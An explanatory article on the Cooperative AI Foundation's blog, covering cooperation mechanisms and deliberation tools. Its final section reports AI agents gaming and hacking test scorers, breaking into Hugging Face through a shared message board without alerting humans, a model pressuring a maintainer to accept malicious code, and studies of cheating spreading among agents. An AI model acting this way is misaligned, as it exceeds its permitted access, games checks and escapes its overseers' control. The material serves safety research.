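# The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog and newsletter: content, slant and readers

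## What do the blog and newsletter publish?

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a British charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and does some itself. It publishes a blog on its website and an email newsletter. The blog has mostly announced the charity's own grants, fellowships and reports, but in the summer of 2026 it also began a series of research articles. Past issues of the newsletter do not seem to be public, so the sign-up pages are the best guide to its content.

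### The Foundation

A commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation on 4 May 2021. Its first $15 million came from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, according to an archived copy of the Foundation's homepage from that year. According to the Charity Commission, the Foundation became a company on 30 June 2021 (*Governing document* entry) and a registered charity on 12 December 2022 (*Governance* entry). The funder changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good). It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the wiki's article *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

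The charity still depends almost entirely on this money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists income of £1,970,726 for the year, of which £1,948,409 came from Polaris Ventures. In 2024 Polaris paid $3.0 million as one instalment of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* page shows total income of £2.37 million for that year, about the same as $3.0 million at the exchange rate then.

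The Cooperative AI Foundation says its mission is to support research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone. By advanced AI it means today's best systems and those of the next 10 to 20 years, together with the people and organisations around them. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records that just over 350 researchers or teams applied for grants that year, and that the charity funded three of them, for a total of £657,000. The charity also chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants, eight with full funding and eight with other benefits. It held a four-day summer school for 46 people, most of them at or near the start of a PhD, and a retreat for 38 senior researchers.

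Online seminars are the most regular part of the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists seven between January and May 2022, none for the next three years, and fifteen between June 2025 and November 2026. Its own research includes a long report, published in February 2025, on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

### Cooperative AI and the prisoner's dilemma

Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at reaching outcomes that benefit everyone involved. The Cooperative AI Foundation's strategy for 2024 gives two reasons for this research. AI systems that are safe on their own may still do harm when they interact, and AI might help people with problems they have failed to solve together, such as war and climate change.

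Much of the blog is about LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind a chatbot. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to take actions towards a goal, such as booking, buying or negotiating, rather than only answer as a plain chatbot does. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that affect one another, often with different owners and goals.

Agents with different owners will often face a social dilemma. Each gains by acting selfishly, or "defecting", but if all defect, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time. Each cell below lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

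| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second agent defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first agent gets more by defecting in both cases, and the second can reason the same way, so two selfish agents end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

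Repeating the game can change the result. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld recalls two famous tournaments of the repeated game, run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The tournaments made a strategy called tit for tat well known. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, an agent that always cooperates collects 30 points, while one that always defects collects 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

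All this assumes that players choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, and AI systems may not do that. A commenter on *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, an introduction that a Foundation staff member posted on the EA Forum, asked what guarantees that a very advanced AI would behave as the rational agent of game theory. That question can't be answered from the payoff table, and several of the Foundation's grants fund experiments on how language models behave in such games.

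Cooperation between AI systems can also harm others. If two sellers' agents agree to keep prices high, they are cooperating at the buyers' expense. Researchers call this collusion, and it is why the 2024 strategy aims to "control" cooperation between AI systems rather than simply encourage it.

### The blog

The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog index listed nine posts up to 20 March 2025: one from 2022, four from 2024 and four from early 2025. The first, in October 2022, was on opponent shaping, a technique by which one learning agent steers what another learns, and the next came eighteen months later. At least seven more posts came out in 2026, four of them research articles. In their report for 2024, the trustees said they planned to hire a communications officer. The charity now has one, which may have helped it keep posting.

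The dates are only a rough guide. The strategy for 2024 is dated 28 July in the index and 11 September on its own page. The list of grants is dated 1 May 2024, but staff were still updating it that December.

Among 21 of the posts, news about funding and available places is much more common than any other kind. The count doesn't include every post, so the proportions are approximate.

| Kind of post | Number |
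|---|---|
| Grants, fellowships and funding calls | 8 |
| Research articles | 5 |
| Reports, strategy and policy | 4 |
| Events and contests | 3 |
| Appointments | 1 |

Some of the funding posts are only a few lines of news, such as the welcome to 14 new PhD fellows or the call for applications to a $10 million fund for multi-agent safety research. Others are more detailed. *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports on a three-month programme in Cape Town, where ten fellows worked with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere.

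The list of grants is the most informative of the group and a reasonable place for a newcomer to start. The December 2024 version (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024) describes twelve projects, with grants from £10,000 to $500,000, and gives each a paragraph in fairly plain language. Joseph Halpern at Cornell University is trying to define what it means for an agent, or a group of agents, to intend something. Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington studies whether self-interested agents develop norms for looking after a shared resource. Ariel Procaccia at Harvard University works on AI that has to serve a group whose members want different things. One of Procaccia's two methods is a form of voting. The other multiplies together the benefits each member would get, so an outcome that leaves one person with nothing scores zero, however well the rest do. By that measure, mutual cooperation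 in the table of payoffs above scores 9, mutual defection 1, and one-sided defection 0.

Such lists can omit recent grants. When the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) updated a later list in July 2025, it still lacked four grants from that year.

Research articles were rare before 2026. In August of that year, a scan by the website-checking service checksite.ru showed that the Foundation's homepage described Oesterheld's July article as the first entry in a "new cooperative AI blog series". Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, writes about how to run a tournament without rewarding players for hurting their rivals. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, describes a platform they built during the Cape Town fellowship, where AI agents argue on behalf of the people they represent. Emanuel Tewolde introduces a way to compare the rules and services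 that make cooperation worthwhile, and Will Anderson, who works for the Foundation, draws lessons from recent security incidents involving several agents. The series relies partly on outside researchers and fellows, most of whom write about their own projects.

Posts about reports are usually short summaries that direct readers to the full report. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) summarises the charity's first review of its own results, from its founding to the end of 2024. Most of the figures in the summary count activity, such as applications, grants and contest submissions. The closest it comes to measuring outcomes is a survey in which 74 per cent of summer-school participants said the event had made them keener on a career in cooperative AI. This is weak evidence, because people who have just enjoyed a course with like-minded students tend to speak well of it, and those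 who want such a career may not go on to have one. Tilli acknowledges that many of the research projects had not finished and that their effects may take years to show.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's event posts combine reporting with argument. *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* describes a student project on bargaining games and names the poster prize winners. Readers outside the field will get more from *‘Supercooperation’*, a post on a workshop about AI and democracy, because it includes views that are awkward for the organisers. The statement participants agreed on most widely was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they are subject to real political incentives.

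The blog covers what the Foundation has funded, hosted and written. It has no regular round-up of other people's research, so readers will need another source to follow the field as a whole.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's homepage also has a notice about a "synthetic citizenry sandbox", which, judging by its name, is a test environment with simulated citizens. FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, built it over nine months with support from the Foundation and the Evens Foundation, a European philanthropy. The notice promises an account of what the partners learnt.

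### The newsletter

No past issues of the newsletter appear to be public. The Foundation has no visible archive, and no copies appeared in searches. Non-subscribers therefore cannot tell how often it goes out, how long it is or what a typical issue contains.

The sign-up invitations give some idea of the newsletter's purpose, though they differ from page to page. On its mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation offers "updates and funding opportunities" to people who join its mailing list. On its homepage, it offers news of upcoming events. *New Report*, the foundation's announcement of its 2025 report on multi-agent risks, invites people who work on the safety, governance or ethics of AI to subscribe to a "newsletter". These are probably all the same list. None of the three invitations mentions a schedule or promises summaries of research or commentary on the news.

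There is also no public figure for the number of subscribers. Tilli's summary of the Impact Report includes numbers for the fellowship, the summer school and the contest, but none for the mailing list. In the "Communication and policy engagement" section of their 2024 report, the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees describe an online curriculum and work on the European Union's code of practice for AI, but do not mention the newsletter.

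The Foundation's communications officer, Natàlia Fernández Ashman, posts short public notices on the EA Forum under the name NataliaFA. The newsletter emails may look quite different. A typical notice announces a seminar, giving the title, date and speaker, a few sentences on the subject and a registration link. The one for May 2026 advertised a talk by Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town on testing how well agents trained only on recorded data work with others. Other notices in 2026 advertised an eight-week online introduction to cooperative AI, the summer school in Canada, and an administrator job paying £50,000 to £55,000 a year. Another announced Anderson's new blog post on security incidents.

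Anyone who mainly wants the events doesn't need the emails. The Cooperative AI Foundation keeps a public calendar of its seminars that people can add to their own, and it posts the recordings on YouTube. Funding calls and new posts also appear on the homepage.

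## How does the blog say AI can help agents and people cooperate?

The blog's most developed proposal for AI agents is to change the rules they interact under so that even a selfish agent does well by cooperating. Experiments in simple games support this fairly well. The blog's boldest proposal for people is to let AI agents join discussions on their behalf. The evidence for this is much weaker, because very few people in a public trial ever corrected what their agent had written for them.

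### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde, 2026) takes the viewpoint of someone designing a platform where AI agents trade, share resources or negotiate. The designer can't control the agents' goals. Developers can train or instruct a model to be considerate, but some won't, and a model may not follow the instruction under strong pressure to earn more. Tewolde therefore compares four ways to change the interaction itself, called cooperation mechanisms.

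With repetition, the same agents meet many times, so a supplier has a reason to give good service today. Reputation applies when agents keep changing partners but each new partner can see how an agent behaved before, as buyers can see a seller's ratings.

Mediation lets agents hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it earns a player 3 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

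Contracting lets agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 3 points. The payoffs become:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **First agent defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since the payments cancel out when both defect. So cooperating is now best whatever the second agent does. Any payment above 2 would be enough, because a player gains only 2 by defecting against a cooperator in the original game.

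### What the theorem guarantees

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the article, includes a theorem that covers all these mechanisms. The theorem relies on two ideas from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. A subgame perfect equilibrium is stricter because the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone follows the plan. This rules out empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

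Tewolde and colleagues consider any one-off game with an outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium. They prove that, with a mechanism in place, the players can get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would get 3 instead of 1.

The proof for repetition uses a "grim trigger", in which everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then everyone defects for good. If each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the game lasts five rounds on average. An agent that always cooperates averages 15 points. One that defects at the start gets 5 in the first round and averages 4 more from the rest, or 9 in all. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

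Tewolde's article leaves out some of the conditions. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation need a high enough chance of another round. The paper proves only a Nash equilibrium for the simpler version of reputation, and also for repetition and the fuller version when agents see only the last few rounds, as they did in the experiments. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not whether agents will achieve it.

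### What happened when language models played

Tewolde and colleagues had six LLM agents play one another in five games and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game, three players chose whether to pay into a pot that grew by half before they split it equally. In a trust game, one player decided how much to invest with another, who could keep the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers could each gain by undercutting the other. In the fifth game, the stag hunt, cooperating is best as long as the other player cooperates too. It served as a check and doesn't count towards the main scores.

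The six agents used five models. Gemini 3 Flash played as two of the agents, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, and the other four used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and AI companies had released stronger ones by the time the article came out in September 2026.

In the scores below, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 what they get if everyone cooperates.

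| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The near-zero score without a mechanism is less alarming than it looks because the researchers told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting does that in a one-off dilemma. We can't infer from the result how the models would behave without that instruction. The other scores are more impressive because the models had the same selfish goal throughout.

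Contracting clearly did better than no mechanism, but the order of the top three mechanisms is less certain. The paper gives margins of ±0.14 for repetition, ±0.08 for mediation and ±0.04 for contracting, so repetition and mediation could easily swap places.

Reputation did badly, even though the theory behind it is about as strong. Tewolde suspects that reputation is harder for a model to use because a contract states the penalty for each action, whereas an agent that sees a partner's history has to work out what it means. Reputation did slightly worse when agents saw more history. Models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history at all. In extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated more under reputation when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models don't seem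 to have been following the reasoning in the proof.

Contracting also needs an outside party to enforce payments, and mediation needs one to run a mediator that every side trusts. Repetition needs neither, so it may work better on a platform with no strong central authority, despite its lower score.

### What happens when successful agents spread

The averages in the table give each of the six agents an equal share of the population. In real use, people would probably copy agents that earn more and drop those that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues modelled this with replicator dynamics, a calculation in which an agent's share grows if it does better than average against the current mix and shrinks if it does worse. They ran 1,000 steps. At each step, if one agent earns a point more than another, its share grows by about 10 per cent relative to the other's.

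Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the score fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the score rose to almost 1. The researchers couldn't run the calculation for reputation, where partners change every round.

Part of the rise came from weak players dropping out. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored only 0.243 in the equal population and often failed to delegate, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. An agent can also lose its advantage when the agents it does well against drop out. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was second best at the start and second worst by the end.

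This is encouraging, but the selection was only among six existing agents. Nobody trained a new agent to get around the rules, as someone with money at stake would try to do. The paper leaves such agents to future work.

Tewolde acknowledges other limits. The experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and other versions might rank differently. Contracting and mediation may have benefited from having every agent propose a contract or mediator and the group vote on the proposals. Reputation might work better if the agents first agreed on what counts as good behaviour. The games are much simpler than a real market. Mechanisms that help agents cooperate could also help them collude against outsiders, so Tewolde wants future tests to examine who benefits and who loses.

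One of those future mechanisms, telling agents how similar they are to their partners, already looks unreliable. The theory is that an agent should cooperate with a partner who tends to make the same decisions. When Tewolde and others tested this in a follow-up, agents cooperated more when the reported similarity was higher, but it made little difference whether the figure came from a meaningful test or was random. Anyone able to fake the figure could presumably exploit that.

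### Fair contests, and agents that shape each other

Caspar Oesterheld applies the same approach to research contests in an article that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in July 2026. Organisers often look for good strategies by having all the entries play one another and rewarding the top scorers. An entrant can then gain by hurting a rival. Suppose two entrants lead with 305 and 300 points, and the one on 300 can give up 1 point to lower the other's score by 10. The spiteful entrant then wins by 299 points to 295.

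Paying entrants for the points they score would remove this incentive, but Oesterheld thinks it impractical. It would reward people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling law. The alternative is to split the entrants at random into groups A and B. Group A plays only against group B, and organisers rank each group separately. Entrants then never compete for a place with anyone they play, so they gain nothing by hurting an opponent.

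The drawback is that each strategy meets fewer opponents. In Oesterheld's example, each of the 40 entrants would face 39 opponents in an ordinary contest and, according to the article, 19 after the split. An even split actually gives 20, since each entrant plays everyone in the other group, while 19 is the number of rivals in an entrant's own group. This error makes little difference. With 20 opponents instead of 39, estimates of how good a strategy is become about 40 per cent noisier.

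How much the split helps depends on the game. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma contests, where players have few ways to hurt others at little loss to themselves, and more in complex games or contests with few serious contenders. The split could also fail if outsiders combined the two rankings and treated the top scorer as the real winner.

The blog's first article, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), discusses a method from Lu and colleagues' *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). An agent using it treats the other player's learning as part of the game, and picks its strategy for each episode taking into account what the other will learn. Against simpler learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned extortion, in which the victim's best response is to cooperate even though the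 extortioner takes most of the gain. But when two such agents played each other, they reached the outcome that was best for both.

### Habermolt and discussion by proxy

The blog also covers cooperation among people. In October 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation: What Would Success Look Like?*, with insights from its research retreat. Two posts from the summer of 2026 describe tools that people have tried.

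One example is Habermolt, a platform that Low and Duys built during their fellowship for what they call AI-delegated deliberation. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people discuss an issue and make recommendations, are slow and expensive and have room for only a few dozen people. Low and Duys want to include people who would otherwise have no say.

Each agent first interviews its user and records their views in its memory. It then looks through open discussions at intervals the user sets, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion for the user. Agents can also propose statements for the group to agree on. Every agent ranks the proposals, and a voting method based on head-to-head comparisons picks the winner. Users can change anything their agent wrote, and the platform then recalculates the result.

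Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) analysed the platform in *HABERMOLT* after it had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is the maximum. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive. The sample includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that the model's own tendencies were displacing its users' views.

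The winning statements also tended to be vague. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten of the discussions. AI judges decided that Habermolt's statements represented the users best, though this still needs checking with the users themselves. For how easily a policymaker could act on the statements, two AI judges gave Habermolt only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

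The most worrying figure is that only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys argue that if people never come back to revise, the agent ends up reflecting the company that built its model instead of the person. They have tried emailing users the agent's action they were most likely to disagree with, but still find it hard to get people to return.

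### Sending robots to the gym

Another objection is that even if an agent got everyone's views right, people would lose a lot by not doing the arguing themselves. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and a trustee of the Foundation, compares delegated discussion to sending a digital double to the gym. "It gets very strong, but you lose your muscles and your friends," Tang says in an interview (Kamiya and Tang, 2026). Tang prefers tools that bring each step back to the people involved, such as Polis, the online platform Taiwan used to find common ground between Uber drivers, taxi drivers and passengers.

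An earlier version of the comparison on archive.tw, a transcript site, was aimed at the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to agree on. The objection fits Habermolt better, because people who use the Habermas Machine write their own opinions and criticise the drafts, while a Habermolt user may not know a discussion is happening.

However, Tang doesn't seem to reject Habermolt. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Tang became one of Habermolt's most active users. At a workshop in Tokyo, Tang (2026) made the gym comparison about people who delegate to AI "blindly", whereas Habermolt at least lets people see what they have delegated.

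Low and Duys accept that much of the value of deliberation lies in the process, and that people's skills could decay if agents deliberate for them. They answer that they want to help where nobody has consulted the public because it would cost too much, not to replace people who already take part. That is a reasonable defence when the alternative is no consultation. It would be weaker if a council that could afford a citizens' assembly chose the cheaper agents instead, and nothing in Habermolt's design prevents that.

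DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* points out that the same tool can strengthen a skill in one setting and replace it in another. Habermolt might help people think if they read the arguments and revised their opinions, but few seem to do so now.

### What people who build these tools expect

The other post reports on a workshop in Seoul on 5 July 2026, which the Foundation co-hosted with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology. At the end, 57 participants cast 1,165 votes, about 20 each, on 33 statements about AI and democracy. They agreed most widely with a warning that most current tools will fail under real political incentives, and disagreed most with a prediction that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents.

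A poll of one small group can't establish that the tools will fail, but the doubts are notable because many of those present build or study such tools and would have reason to be optimistic. Their doubts also point to a gap in Habermolt's trial. Low and Duys found that people rarely check on their agents when little depends on the result. If a discussion decided something important, users might pay more attention, but people would also have more reason to cheat. The builders acknowledge that someone could shift the outcome by entering several agents or pushing one towards an extreme position.

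Participants thought AI worked best in narrower roles, and the Foundation's post gives examples. In one district of Seoul, fifty randomly chosen residents discussed climate policy while AI helped other citizens write submissions and sorted those submissions for the assembly. In Japan, a political party called Team Mirai uses a chatbot to collect people's problems and draft proposals. The party puts divisive questions to a direct vote, and it receives the AI's summary of what someone said only if that person confirms it. Habermolt could require the same confirmation before an opinion counts, though this would take up some of the time the agent is supposed to save users.

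## What dangers does the blog see when many AI agents interact?

The blog mainly warns that AI agents that are safe individually may be dangerous in a group. Incidents and experiments from 2026 support this, especially for cheating, which can spread quickly from one agent to another. The evidence is much weaker for the blog's more alarming prediction that rogue groups of agents will take on increasingly ambitious goals. Its policy proposals are reasonable but don't specify who should do what.

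### Three ways a group can fail

Most of the blog's ideas about risk come from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report that Lewis Hammond, the Foundation's research director, wrote with 43 co-authors. The report distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible actions. The researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers built the clash into the training, so the result doesn't measure how common such failures are. They expect the problem to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating.

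Conflict has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. In a mixed-motive game, where interests partly agree and partly clash, any outcome counts as conflict if some agent could do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma therefore counts. One-sided defection leaves the victim with nothing but doesn't count, because the victim could gain only at the other player's expense. Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models avoided collapse only 54 per cent of the time, though today's models are much stronger.

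Collusion, or unwanted cooperation, may already have raised petrol prices in Germany, where stations began to adopt automatic pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 9 per cent at stations with competitors, and by 28 per cent where only two rivals operated. This is the most convincing of the examples because it comes from a real market, although the software was far simpler than an LLM agent.

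Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. They say that the factors overlap and that there may be others.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, which can lead to deception or failed deals |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters how the whole group behaves |
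| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they use binding commitments as threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
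| Multi-agent security | Attackers can use groups of agents, or exploit the connections between them |

Agents that are safe alone might be unsafe together for several reasons. Agents that faithfully serve different people can still fight if those people's interests clash. Small errors can also build up. If each of 50 agents in a chain gets its step right 99 per cent of the time, the chain works only about 60 per cent of the time. Finally, agents can combine harmless abilities into a harmful one.

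Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, so their report isn't a judgment on whether to build them. A later version of *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, adopted the report's three failures and seven factors.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the report in February 2025, it said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, Will Anderson thought that several had. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses three cases:

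- In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a hacking group had used a team of Claude agents for espionage.
- In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code during a security test. Copies of the model had also coordinated with one another across separate test runs.
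- In July 2026 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

People directed the espionage campaign, whereas the agents in the other two cases went beyond what anyone had asked. The espionage case therefore shows how attackers can misuse a group of agents, but not whether agents would misbehave on their own.

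The OpenAI case is the best documented. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on the same day as Anderson's article, so it is a useful check on his account. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test whose designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

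Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The broad account is well supported, but the detailed counts of agents' reasoning and goals are less certain.

### Safety in groups

Anderson's first lesson is that a group of agents can lack the safety properties its members have. The espionage case is good evidence that this applies to monitoring. Anthropic's monitoring failed because each agent's share of the work looked harmless on its own.

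The evidence that working together makes agents more capable is more mixed. In the OpenAI case, agents used discoveries that others had posted, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that one long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But Anderson also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as separate agents when both processed the same amount of text. Anderson plausibly suggests that working together matters more in a real attack, where speed gives defenders less time to respond, but the experiment didn't test this.

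It is harder to tell whether the group made its members behave worse. Anderson concedes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Most agents had their own reasons to join. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, Wijk and colleagues found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

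Peer influence still mattered for some agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weaker safeguards against hacking. The incident therefore shows what agents may do when no one is watching closely, but it shows little about how often ordinary monitoring would miss such behaviour.

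### When many copies go wrong at once

Anderson warns that a model may behave well in most settings but badly in a particular situation. If thousands of copies meet that situation together, or influence one another, they may all behave badly at once. This differs from the danger that people who worry about AI takeover often imagine, in which a system pursues a hidden goal wherever it runs. To guard against copies failing together, Anderson recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, preferably from a different family.

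On 11 July, the share of OpenAI agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The agents may have influenced each other, but most were copies of one model with similar tasks and instructions, so they might have acted alike even without much influence. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to control what each agent sees.

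*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that their instructions forbade. In the main experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work.

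The cheat spread even when it was caught. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The effect may come partly from the agents learning how to cheat. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was their only working example. But approval mattered too, because agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted.

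These results support Anderson's claim that bad behaviour can spread, but they don't show that it always will. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate in the networks to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so we don't know how often such outbreaks would start in ordinary use.

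A more reassuring study that Anderson cites, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), tested whether ideas could spread through teams of six coding agents. The researchers gave one agent a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans, and told it to convert the others. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completely resisted AI supremacy, but some models adopted it, including Gemini 3 Flash. A short advance warning made agents almost immune. The researchers concluded that the risk was real but limited for now.

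The two studies may differ because Vaid's cheat helped agents finish their work, while a belief in AI supremacy only distracted them. If so, developers should worry more about useful shortcuts than about strange ideologies. A general warning may also be less effective when breaking a rule brings a reward, since all of Vaid's agents had instructions not to cheat.

Anderson also suggests that the result may be reassuring because researchers find it hard to invent ideas as catchy as those that would arise naturally. People could use this explanation as an excuse to dismiss any reassuring experiment, but Vaid's results give it some support. Agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents, but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

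Agents in a group don't always go along with cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind study in which agents picked up fake mathematical proofs from a shared library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 per cent of the agents resisted by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints. But they had no way to stop the cheating.

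### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson's boldest claim is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Anderson gives three reasons. Agents with ambitious goals need help, so they have more reason to recruit others. Within a group, an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to seek influence, which may help the goal spread. And if companies shut down some groups, the most persistent and secretive will survive.

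Anderson calls the evidence from the OpenAI case mixed. Agents looked for others after getting stuck, as the argument predicts, but Anderson notes that the group stayed focused on the test and never developed larger aims. Wijk and colleagues report something similar, though they found the agents more interested in the scorer than in the answers. The agents' methods became more ambitious, from asking one another for help to attacking another company, which is worrying in itself but isn't evidence that their goals grew.

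The investigation also weakens the argument about recruitment. Anderson expects that, as models improve, the agents that get stuck will mostly be those with ambitious goals. But the agents in this case got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and even a much better model with modest goals would fail an impossible task.

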